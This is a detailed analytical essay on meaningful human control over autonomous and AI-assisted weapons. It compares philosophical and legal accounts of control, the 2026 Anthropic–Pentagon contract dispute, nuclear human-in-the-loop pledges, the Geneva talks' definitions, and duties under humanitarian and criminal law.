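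Wood objects to the demand for human control over each individual attack, which he calls a "ban in disguise". He argues that it would rule out off-the-loop weapons by definition, including many missile defences. Some campaigners would accept a ban on off-the-loop weapons, since Human Rights Watch has openly called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the objection about missile defences is harder for them to dismiss.

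The comparison with artillery in the second premise is imperfect because a gunner chooses roughly where the shell will land, whereas an autonomous weapon may hit anything in its area that matches its settings. Wood's remedy is to narrow the area, the time and the settings until nearly everything that matches is a lawful target. This could work at sea or along a front that civilians have left. It would be much harder in a city, where soldiers and civilians share the same streets and traffic changes by the hour.

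The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. Wood says that a man who fires a gun blindly into the air still has control of the gun but exercises that control with gross negligence. If control can be this minimal, having it does not make an attack acceptable. A careful commander differs from a reckless one in knowing the weapon and the place. Wood therefore still demands understanding, but at the moment of deployment rather than the moment of attack, and his argument does not support sending out a weapon in ignorance.

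### Anthropic, OpenAI and the limits in a contract

If designers share in human control, their judgement might include refusing to let the military use their product in certain ways. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, clashed over such a refusal in 2026. Liang reports that on 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

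Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon held that the law should set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. The White House memorandum of June made a related argument, that troops must be able to depend on their AI systems, so no company should be able to disable or materially change one without the government's approval.

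According to the Lieber Institute article, OpenAI reached an agreement that referred to existing policy requirements for human control. For weapons, such a reference protects only as much as the policy does, and Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that select their own targets. The protection also depends on whether the contract fixes the policy as it stood at signing or follows each new edition.

The idea of spreading judgement over a weapon's life does not settle who was right. Anthropic knows more than any commander about how its models fail, but less about the mission. The company has less need of a veto if its warnings reach the testers and the testers can stop an unreliable weapon. But if officials can set those warnings aside because a use is lawful, a contract limit may be the only way for the designer's judgement to have any effect.

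### Whether anyone understands the particular attack

Everyone in the table could do their job competently and still nobody would understand why the drone is about to hit this vehicle, because nobody has combined what each of them knows. An engineer knows that the software struggles at dusk but has never heard of the valley where the drone is flying. The commander knows the valley and its tractors but has only the midday error rate. The operator sees a drone in good working order.

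Defenders of the view reply that no single operator ever exercised all the human judgement involved in using a weapon. In much artillery fire, an observer sees the target, other soldiers work out the aim and the gun crew fires at something it cannot see. Few people would say the gun is out of control because the loader doesn't know what it will hit. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM missile also relies on the judgement of engineers and testers he has never met.

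This is a good answer to anyone who wants the operator to know everything. But the artillery observer has seen the target and can ask the gun crew to stop firing if a school bus drives up. Some of what matters about the drone is known only to engineers who may have left the project years before. It is available in the valley only if they wrote it down and someone there has read it. And if the radio link fails, nobody sees the vehicle before the drone strikes.

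Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers whose work Wood discusses, require that a system's actions be traceable to a proper moral understanding in at least one relevant person. Judgement spread over design, command and use can meet a condition like this, but for each fact that would change the decision, either someone who can still act must know it or an earlier limit must have made it irrelevant. A commander who keeps the drone over empty moorland largely removes the need for anyone to recognise a tractor, but that need remains over farmland at dusk. The third view differs from this one on whether the person who decides on the attack must meet that need.

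When judgement moves to earlier stages, accountability does not always move with it. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. Software cannot take the blame, but the official did not include the people who chose its training data. If their choices shape the attack and the operator answers for it, he is in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Under the American position in Geneva, those who design or approve a weapon are also accountable.

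The view also makes control depend on stages that governments are tempted to rush. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. Under the order, lawyers should finish reviewing these weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials are to issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and to consider the danger of delay alongside the danger of use.

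This is defensible, since troops under drone attack are in danger while they wait, and the order does not change the rules on operational use. But lawyers on a short deadline depend heavily on what testers have already found. Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds. The Senate bill, by contrast, would make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

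## The view that control requires understanding by the person who decides

On the third view, the person who decides on an attack must understand it for there to be control, however well engineers and commanders do their work. On this view, Brandt does not control the strikes he approves, because he knows too little to have a reason to approve or reject them.

### From control to understanding

The argument has four steps:

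1. To control an outcome is to be able to make it otherwise for reasons. A sleeper who knocks over a glass affects the glass but does not control it.
2. To act for reasons, a person must know roughly what will happen if he approves and if he refuses, and why one would be better than the other.
3. A person without that knowledge can still block or release an attack, but he transmits a decision and does not make it.
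4. Control over an attack must lie with someone who decides on that attack, and not only with people who made earlier choices.

So if the person who decides on an attack lacks this knowledge, nobody controls it, even though his console records an approval.

Those who think a deliberate act is enough hold that control has nothing to do with reasons and means only that nothing happens unless an authorised person acts. Defenders of the nuclear system can also accept that a launch crew only transmits a decision, since the President is supposed to have made it. This defence fails if the President knows only what the warning computers report.

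Wood, who defends weapons that nobody supervises, denies that control requires knowledge. In his example, a man who fires a gun blindly has control of it and is grossly negligent. On this view, Brandt would also have control, and his ignorance would be a lack of care. The dispute is partly about the word "control", but it affects who is blamed. Carelessness means failing to do something one could have done, which does not describe Brandt.

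Some people think human judgement can be spread over the design, command and use of a weapon. They agree that someone must understand, but deny that it must be the person who decides on the attack. This is the most serious disagreement, because both sides can accept everything else in the argument.

Some writers accept the whole argument and conclude that human control is unachievable, since machines take in more data than any person could check. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), the American military lawyer Jason DiNapoli replies that a person need not review everything the machine reviewed, just as a conductor need not play every instrument. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a conductor can hear a wrong note but Brandt has no way of noticing a wrong coordinate.

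### What each statement of the view added

In 2013, Article 36 was already asking for more than a button press. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists the group's three original requirements. A human operator had to start the attack by a positive action, the people responsible had to be accountable for the outcome, and operators and planners needed adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and later effects, and why this particular object had been suggested as a target. Brandt starts the attack by a positive action but has almost none of this information.

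Horowitz and Scharre, then at an American think tank, wanted a definition of meaningful human control that armed forces could meet. They describe a person in a room who presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires the weapon, but they consider this control "far from meaningful". In their definition, operators make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Engineers must also design and test the weapon for effective control, and the operators need proper training.

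Horowitz and Scharre hold that a person knows enough if they can judge whether the attack is lawful. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of experts, had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without perfect, real-time awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

They say that a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has meaningful control, although sensors and computers supply what he knows about its position. He also knows how his missile behaves, what targets to expect and what is going on around him, and he uses all this to make a judgement. Relying on machines does not by itself deprive a person of control, but Brandt, unlike the pilot, has nothing to compare with the machines' output.

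In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for the Geneva talks in April 2016, Heather Roff, a researcher in international relations, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 write that someone who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in a substantive sense. They argue that the user must understand the outcome sought, the technology and the context, and must act while the information about the context is still relevant. An order to attack a tank formation could therefore lapse once the tanks have scattered.

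Roff and Moyes want human judgement applied to each attack, at the tactical level. A general who approved the campaign cannot supply it, because a weapon's effects are harder to predict over a larger area and a longer time. The person who must understand is the commander who weighs what this weapon will probably do in this place, though someone else may release it. If Brandt's commander had studied and chosen the target, leaving Brandt only to release the weapon, the commander could have had control. Roff and Moyes admit that nobody has fixed the practical limits of a single "attack", which may include several targets. A state could exploit that gap by calling a whole day of hunting for targets one attack.

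A person may also have all the means of control and not use them. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects that "meaningful" control can amount to a checklist and a kill switch that nobody touches. He proposes "mindful human control", which adds attention and self-knowledge. A mindful operator concentrates on the decision and notices when he is tired, biased or short of information. The interface can help by requiring him to check other sources for signs of nearby civilians before approving an attack.

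This addition is useful for Adler, who might ignore her video at the end of a long watch. It helps Brandt much less, because he can give a coordinate his full attention for twenty seconds and learn nothing about what is there. At best he will realise that he doesn't know enough, and then he needs superiors who accept a refusal. Holland Michel also suggests that investigators judge a user's conduct by a reasonable standard of mindfulness. Unless they first ask what the user could have known, this standard might increase the blame on people like Brandt.

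DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop describing human control in terms of loops and to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting. He defines control of a system as generally meaningful if a human can "understand and shape its outcomes". He would apply this standard even to software that proposes targets but falls outside the American directive.

DiNapoli agrees that control requires understanding, but he also **makes the required understanding depend on a person's job** and doesn't always demand it of the operator. A soldier who fires a mortar need not know Newtonian physics, but no army should give him a mortar that its own designers don't understand. In another of his examples, an analyst carefully words a request to an AI platform for ten priority targets. DiNapoli says her control is an illusion if the developers don't understand how the platform produces its list. In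 his view, people can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, is more concerned with **whether anyone can foresee the effects**. Its 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC calls for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. Wood recommends much the same limits to careful commanders, but the ICRC wants them to be legally binding.

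DiNapoli's comparison of definitions includes an earlier list, from 2017, in which the ICRC asked that operators understand the weapon, its environment and how the two interact. The interaction belongs on the list because some errors arise only from the combination. Adler's software may work well at noon, but at dusk it shows tractors as tanks on her screen.

### Tracking and tracing

The most developed theory of this kind comes from philosophy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that neither presence in the loop nor a causal contribution is enough for control. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if whatever produces it responds to reasons. In one example, someone with agoraphobia sees a good reason to go out and help a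 person in the street but cannot bring himself to do it. Similarly, an operator whose superiors will not accept a refusal can recognise a reason to refuse but can't act on it. Brandt fails at an earlier step, because he cannot recognise the reason.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into a **tracking condition**, which requires the whole system, including its operators and software, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room during a Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final between the same two players. The fan returns, sees Federer win match point and concludes that he is this year's champion. Federer does go on to win this year, so the belief is true, but it does not track the result because the fan would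 have believed the same if Federer had lost.

In a weapon system, tracking has two parts. The system must register any children at the target, without reporting children who aren't there. It must then change what it does when such facts change what people have reason to do. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with ordinary control engineering, which emphasises the causal link between a controller and a machine, a link Brandt has to his weapon.

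An operator can make a large difference to tracking. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that 10 of the software's 100 proposals are wrong. Brandt's review leaves the error rate at 1 in 10. Adler approves 90 per cent of the correct proposals but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones, so she releases 81 correct strikes and 2 wrong ones, an error rate of about 1 in 40.

If a share *e* of the proposals are wrong, and the operator approves right ones at a rate *a* and wrong ones at a rate *b*, errors make up *eb* / (*eb* + (1 − *e*)*a*) of the approved strikes. The gap between *a* and *b* measures how much the approvals depend on what is at the target. It is 0.7 for Adler and zero for Brandt.

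Good figures from one setting do not prove tracking, however. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Adler could make the same sort of mistake if she refused every blurred image, which would work only as long as the tractors happened to be the blurred ones.

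Tracking doesn't make a system good. A commander who wants to destroy a village may have a weapon that follows his wishes perfectly. Under the theory, this means only that he controls the weapon and is therefore responsible.

The **tracing condition** requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral understanding of it and of their own responsibility for what it does. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink beforehand. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

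A pilot's case is closer to Adler's and Brandt's. Modern airliners have systems that steer them out of collisions, and in a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to those systems. He has a duty to check beforehand that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible when he later cannot act. But he also depends on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they failed him, the responsibility may lie with them. Designers have a duty not to make his checks impossible. Brandt would also have had a duty to check if he had been allowed to ask what the software could do.

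DiNapoli uses an example to show how tracing might work after a mistake. A commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat, aged thirty to forty, within a small area, and it kills a civilian. If several men there fitted the description, the commander and his intelligence staff are mainly at fault. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, its designers and testers may be responsible. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart, but nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its operators may be responsible.

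### Four things to understand

In these accounts, "understanding" can refer to an operator's understanding of at least four things: the system in general, the particular recommendation, the target and its surroundings, and the consequences of the choice. Adler and Brandt differ more on some of these than on others.

| What there is to understand | A question for the operator | Adler | Brandt |
|---|---|---|---|
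| The system | When does the software go wrong? | It mistakes farm machinery for armour at dusk | He has no idea |
| This recommendation | Why did the software choose this object? | She sees only its label, "tank" | He sees only a coordinate |
| The target and its surroundings | What is there, and who is nearby? | She has drone video and a patrol's report | He sees only a coordinate |
| The consequences | What will happen if you approve, refuse or wait? | She can judge this only if she knows the weapon's effects | He knows only that a weapon will hit the coordinate |

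Knowing the system is like knowing how often a medical test gives a false alarm. Adler would know when to be suspicious, but not whether this object is a tractor. To understand this recommendation, she would need to know which features of the image led the software to label the object a tank. If the software had relied on a long shadow, she could discount the label. Whether a modern AI model can reliably explain its output this way is a separate problem.

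Adler doesn't need that account if she can see the target clearly herself. A turret and tracks on the video are better evidence than any explanation of the software's reasoning. So an operator needs to understand the recommendation mostly when she has little independent information about the target. This affects what governments should buy, because a second camera may help Brandt more than an explanation from the same software that made the mistake.

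Adler cannot determine **the consequences** from the video alone. Even if the object is a tank, she may not know whether the blast will reach a farmhouse behind it. She also needs to know what could happen if she refuses, since a tank she spares might fire on the patrol.

Waiting is a third choice, and DiNapoli gives an example where it matters. An armed Reaper drone with no human control follows enemy fighters through a crowded town. It waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires, killing them and several civilians. DiNapoli supposes that the strike is lawful because the civilian deaths are not excessive for the military gain. But one block later, the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians. A human who knew this might have waited, even though the earlier strike was lawful.

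Horowitz and Scharre's threshold seems a little low in light of this example. Someone who knows enough to judge a strike lawful may not know enough to see that waiting a minute would allow a better one. Demanding this of an operator every time would be too much, since a minute's delay can also let the fighters escape. But if control means being able to act for reasons, those reasons must include some that the law leaves to the person's conscience.

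### How the objections fare

The most common complaint is that the standard is vague. Holland Michel points out that "meaningful" control can mean anything from a hand on the trigger to an engineer's work on the targeting software. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that the phrase could become an empty platitude if left undefined, and *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* still calls the concept relatively vague and contested in law.

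Roff and Moyes reply that the word "meaningful" mainly marks what diplomats still have to work out. Article 36 (2016) likewise says it has always presented the phrase as a way to structure the debate. DiNapoli adds that lawyers are comfortable using the "reasonable person" standard. He also quotes the legal scholar Charlie Trumbull, who observes that the law of war already requires "all feasible precautions" and that states' practice clarifies what that means.

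But courts gave the "reasonable person" standard some of its meaning through a long series of published cases, and they seldom examine targeting decisions. Practice can also lower a standard while clarifying it. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that decades of automated air defence have already shaped what states accept as enough control. Operators of those systems often have only a couple of seconds to decide. If practice sets the standard, states may come to regard Brandt's twenty seconds as ample time.

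The complaint is therefore fair when a government uses the phrase without elaborating. It has less force against the argument itself, because one can ask Brandt what is at the coordinate and who is nearby, and so find out whether he knows.

Another objection is that **soldiers use many weapons they do not understand**. DiNapoli's mortar is one example, and few riflemen could explain the chemistry of a cartridge. The reply is that these soldiers have functional understanding. They know roughly where the round will land and what it will do, and someone has chosen the target for reasons that do not depend on chemistry. Targeting software is different because it helps determine what to attack. If Brandt doesn't know how it does this and has no other evidence, he lacks understanding of the target as well as the software.

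A gun crew that cannot see its target only carries out the observer's decision. The objection succeeds only against standards that require complete awareness of the target area.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven raise a harder problem for the view, because on their theory **the person who understands may be a designer**. Tracing requires understanding in someone who designs the system or interacts with it. On tracking, they say that a system may be under meaningful human control even if it does not always respond to its operator's reasons, provided it responds well enough to those of designers, programmers or legislators. So their theory does not establish that the person who decides on an attack must understand it.

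One reply is that tracing mainly settles who is responsible, and someone can be responsible for an attack they can no longer affect. A drunk driver, for example, is to blame for a crash even though he was hardly in control of the car. Similarly, an engineer who chose poor training images may deserve blame for a strike years later, but that doesn't give anyone at the scene a reason to call it off.

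Tracking is harder to answer in this way, because a designer's reasons can keep guiding the machine after the design work is finished. But the machine can respond only to facts the designer provided for. It may hold fire near school buses if it was programmed to, but if the designer never thought of tractors at dusk, the system will not respond to them unless someone else can.

This objection holds, and it narrows the view. Over empty moorland, the operator need not understand the particular attack. Elsewhere, the person who must understand it is the last one who can act on the facts that earlier limits did not settle. That person may be a commander rather than the operator. In Brandt's case it is Brandt, because nobody else will look at the target.

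The last objection is that the demand for understanding **could forbid defensive systems that save lives**. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire on incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision, without a separate button press for each target. DiNapoli describes one American system, the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar (C-RAM), which fires hundreds of small shells at projectiles about to hit a base. A human certifies the target, but a former operator told DiNapoli's source that this begins to reach the limit of human reaction. If an operator had to understand each shot before it was fired, people on the base would die in the meantime.

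Some supporters might accept a broad prohibition. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that campaigners cite the difficulty of establishing meaningful control as a reason to ban autonomous weapons. But the ICRC doesn't want to ban all of them, and Horowitz and Scharre wrote their definition so that existing defensive systems would meet it. On their account, people control such a system by setting its rules of engagement, deciding when to switch it on, and monitoring it so they can switch it off.

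That is a good reply for C-RAM. Its target is a mortar round in the air rather than a person, so the officer who switches the system on can know nearly everything that matters about what it will hit, though he still needs to know what is in the line of fire beyond it. The operator has little control over any single shot, but the lives a weapon saves can justify using it even when nobody controls each shot. Defending C-RAM on that ground would be more honest than saying that the operator's button press keeps a human in control.

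So the objection defeats a rule that the operator must understand every shot, but not the claim that somebody must understand what the system will fire at. That understanding is harder to achieve when the targets include aircraft, because an aircraft may carry civilians and the officer who switched the system on cannot rule this out in advance. Bode finds that poor awareness, complexity and speed contributed to air defences shooting down airliners and friendly aircraft, even though a human was in or on the loop.

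## Whether the rules demand understanding or only a human role

If control requires someone to understand an attack, it matters whether any rule obliges governments to ensure that someone does. In their nuclear pledges, governments promise a human role but don't specify what that human must know. For conventional weapons, states in Geneva included language on understanding in a draft, then softened it before adopting the text. The older law of armed conflict is more demanding because it already requires those who plan or decide on an attack to find out what they are attacking.

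### Nuclear pledges

Before a nuclear strike, people and machines inform a leader, the leader decides, and forces carry out the order. The official texts collected by the Arms Control Association cover different parts of this sequence.

| Text | Informing the decision | Making the decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Covers critical actions | Assumes that states decide | Covers critical actions |
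| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Covers critical actions | Assumes that the President decides | Covers critical actions |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Not covered | Assumes that the President decides | Covered |
| US report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | Covered | Assumes that the President decides | Covered |

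Section 1638, the only statute among them, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The clause protects the steps that follow the decision, such as two officers turning their keys. Lin's imagined chain, with no human between the sensors and the President, would be consistent with it as long as people carried out the resulting order.

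The 2022 pledges go further. The three allies promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing or executing a nuclear decision, and the American review promised a human "in the loop" for the same actions. But neither text requires that the people who help produce a warning have the means to recognise a false alarm.

In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and it probably is. But the new wording omits the phrase about all critical actions, so a government can no longer exempt a step by calling it non-critical. The omission could also let a government claim that it kept a human in the loop for "informing" because one officer somewhere in the chain signed off a finished assessment.

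Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed only that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". If a leader ordered a launch on a computer's advice, and machines transmitted the order and fired the missiles, either government could still claim to have kept its word.

China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says that humans must take ultimate responsibility and that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". Codes and locks serve the same purpose, but neither they nor the paper's wording addresses an order from a misinformed leader.

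Russia reported to the 2026 treaty conference that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (unofficial translation) in its nuclear affairs. Taken literally, this is a stronger claim than that a human is in the loop, since a person who approves every request decides very little. But Russia also opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Without some such term, other states have no agreed way to ask how much the human decides.

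Pakistan is the only state in the Association's survey to endorse "meaningful" human control over nuclear decisions, and it does not define the word either. As of July 2026, the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put any of these promises into practice.

### Understanding in the Geneva draft

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) worked through drafts of a possible instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, refers to understanding several times, but in weaker language than it uses for its prohibitions.

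The draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It also says that human judgement and control is "needed", but only that states "should" take measures to achieve it. States should test the weapon in realistic conditions and train commanders and operators, so that people understand its capabilities and limitations. They should also provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias as far as possible. A human should assess the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and attack targets.

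The drone built around Adler's software attacks armoured vehicles without approval. Realistic tests should reveal that it mistakes tractors for tanks at dusk, and training should teach the operator this. People would then understand the system and its likely effects, but nobody would have to know about the particular vehicle the drone is about to hit unless the human legal assessment extends to each target.

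The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that users' functional understanding is "a key component of meaningful human control", and it welcomed the measures on interfaces and training. It also wanted to turn the recommendations on testing and training into law, and in its *Box IV* (2026) it proposed deleting a phrase that distinguished them from states' legal obligations.

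### What the final report kept

On 3 September 2026, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained a change to the clause on understanding. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, he said that an understanding is "difficult to ensure", so the clause would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". The group kept that wording in its final report, which it adopted by consensus the following night. He presented the report a week later and, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood".

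Suppose a state tests its drone and records its error rate at dusk, but the operators never read the document. The state would have fallen short under the December wording because the operators did not understand the drone's limits, but it may have done enough under the new wording because someone could have read the document. The chair had a point, because no government can guarantee what an operator understands. But a government can train operators and check what they have learned, so the difficulty was not a strong reason to stop requiring understanding itself.

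Other changes made the clause harder to apply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons. In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the requirements of testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control. Without them, a state has little guidance on what would show that people can understand a weapon.

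Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. Russia had long objected to these terms. The United States' position is more surprising because its own directive on autonomous weapons calls for technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023) links that clause to the spread of deep learning, which often produces systems that are hard to explain. The United States may object less to explainability than to an international text that calls for it. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that the United States sought flexibility on human judgment in particular.

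The adopted phrase for human control also differs from the December draft, which called for "human judgement and control". Three days before the adoption, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach the word "human" to both nouns. The chair and the Turkish delegation both refer to the adopted phrase as "control and human judgment". That wording requires only the judgment to be human, so a state could argue that software which keeps a drone inside a set area provides the control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless summarises the report as affirming human control as well as judgment.

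### Weapons outside the definition

These measures apply only to lethal autonomous weapons systems. The December draft defines such a system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator in those tasks. Brandt intervenes by pressing the button. If his system cannot release a weapon until he does, the draft did not cover it, and its recommendations on training and interfaces did not apply to him.

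Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that a state might keep a weapon outside the definition by giving a human a nominal part in just one function, because the definition joins identification, selection and engagement with "and". For example, a clerk could confirm that the object on a screen is a vehicle, while the machine chose which vehicles to attack and attacked them. Sari would define these weapons by selection and engagement alone, and treat identification as part of selection.

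The final text narrows the gap but does not close it. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair put on record hours before the adoption that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition. The test is what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. The definition would therefore cover a drone like the Altius if it could attack without an operator's approval and only procedure required that approval. It would also cover Brandt's system if someone could turn off the need for his approval, but not if the designers had made the system incapable of firing until he pressed the button, however little he knew when he pressed it.

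A state could therefore avoid the measures by adding an approval button to the weapon. The weapon would at least be under positive control, but the definition cannot distinguish Adler's approval from Brandt's.

Software that only proposes targets would normally fall outside the definition as well, because a human formally selects the target. Conn et al. (2025) warn that a focus on lethal autonomous weapons systems may lead lawmakers to overlook other risky systems, which could then cause harm. Decision-support systems are an example, since an operator may approve their proposals with no better information than Brandt has.

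The final definition also appears to exclude weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that this means a group that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system identifies which objects belong to it, the definition still covers the system.

This distinction is hard to apply to Just Security's example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after tanks that then scatter. The brigade chose which tank formation to attack, which suggests that the definition excludes the swarm, but drones that can find the scattered tanks again can probably hunt any tank, which points the other way. The chair asked states to read the definition's two sentences consistently, but he also called it a "working characterization", and states can still revise it.

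### What humanitarian law already requires

International humanitarian law applies to an attack whether or not the weapon meets the Geneva definition. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its targets are lawful. Türkiye and the United States are not parties to the Protocol, but Sari notes in his Lieber Institute article that the Pentagon's law of war manual also lists feasible precautions, beginning with a review of how accurate and reliable the information is.

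Sari divides verification into four tasks that the attacker must carry out: gathering information about the target, judging whether that information is reliable, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a thing, and confirming that this object is the one to be attacked. An attacker who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets must still establish that the vehicle on the sensor is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". The rule of proportionality also requires knowledge, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it.

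Adler has the means to attempt all four tasks, but Brandt can attempt none of them. Whether Brandt breaks the rule depends partly on whether he is someone who decides upon the attack. If he is, he must verify the target, which his superiors have made impossible. If he is not, someone else must verify it, and his approval is not the human decision his government promised. A government cannot consistently call his approval the decision and also deny that he has a duty to verify.

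The word "feasible" in Article 57 gives armed forces some leeway when an incoming missile leaves them little time to decide. It should give them less leeway when time is short because a commander wants to approve more strikes per hour, although the article does not specify how far an army's self-imposed pace can limit what is feasible.

With an autonomous weapon, people may have no chance to confirm the target before the strike. Sari gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can circle an area without prior information about any target's location. It compares radar signals with a stored library, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. People decide in advance which radars are lawful targets and how close the match must be, and the weapon then selects the radar it attacks.

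The ICRC holds that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful, and that the user must be satisfied, when activating a weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari replies that at that moment there is no particular object to verify. If humans had to make every legal determination in advance, he argues, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, and the ICRC does not accept that conclusion. He therefore interprets the draft's "assessment of legal obligations by a human" as requiring a human to answer for the assessment, but not to carry out every part of it.

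Sari's argument is strong where civilians and soldiers mix, but weaker where a commander can rule civilians out. If a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships, there may be little left to verify about each one. Lawyers disagree about whether the "specific military objective" of an attack can be a whole class of targets (SIPRI, 2023). If it can, a commander who knows the area may be able to meet the requirement before launch.

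Under Sari's interpretation, people may hand a verification task to a machine only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform it and can account for the result afterwards. This condition requires a form of functional understanding as well as a human role. Sari found support for it in a June draft, which required weapons to be adequately predictable and explainable, but the states removed those terms before adopting the final report.

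### Criminal liability and knowledge

The duty to verify requires people to gather information before an attack, whereas criminal liability depends mostly on what they knew when they attacked. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge. He commits a war crime if he intentionally attacks civilians, or if he causes clearly excessive civilian harm with an attack that he knew would cause it. Sari cites the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, in which the appeals judges considered what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the particular object attacked.

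Suppose Adler and Brandt each approve a strike on a tractor and kill the farmer driving it. If Adler recognised the farmer on her video and approved anyway, a prosecutor would have a case. Brandt saw only a coordinate and believed it marked a tank, so he probably lacked the knowledge required for a conviction. An operator is therefore safer from prosecution the less he knows, which gives an army little incentive to inform him.

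Brandt's commander may also avoid criminal liability. A commander can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent crimes that he knew, or should have known, his forces were committing, but if Brandt committed no crime, his commander had none to prevent. Prosecutors could still charge a commander for his own conduct if he ordered the system's use knowing that it would strike civilians.

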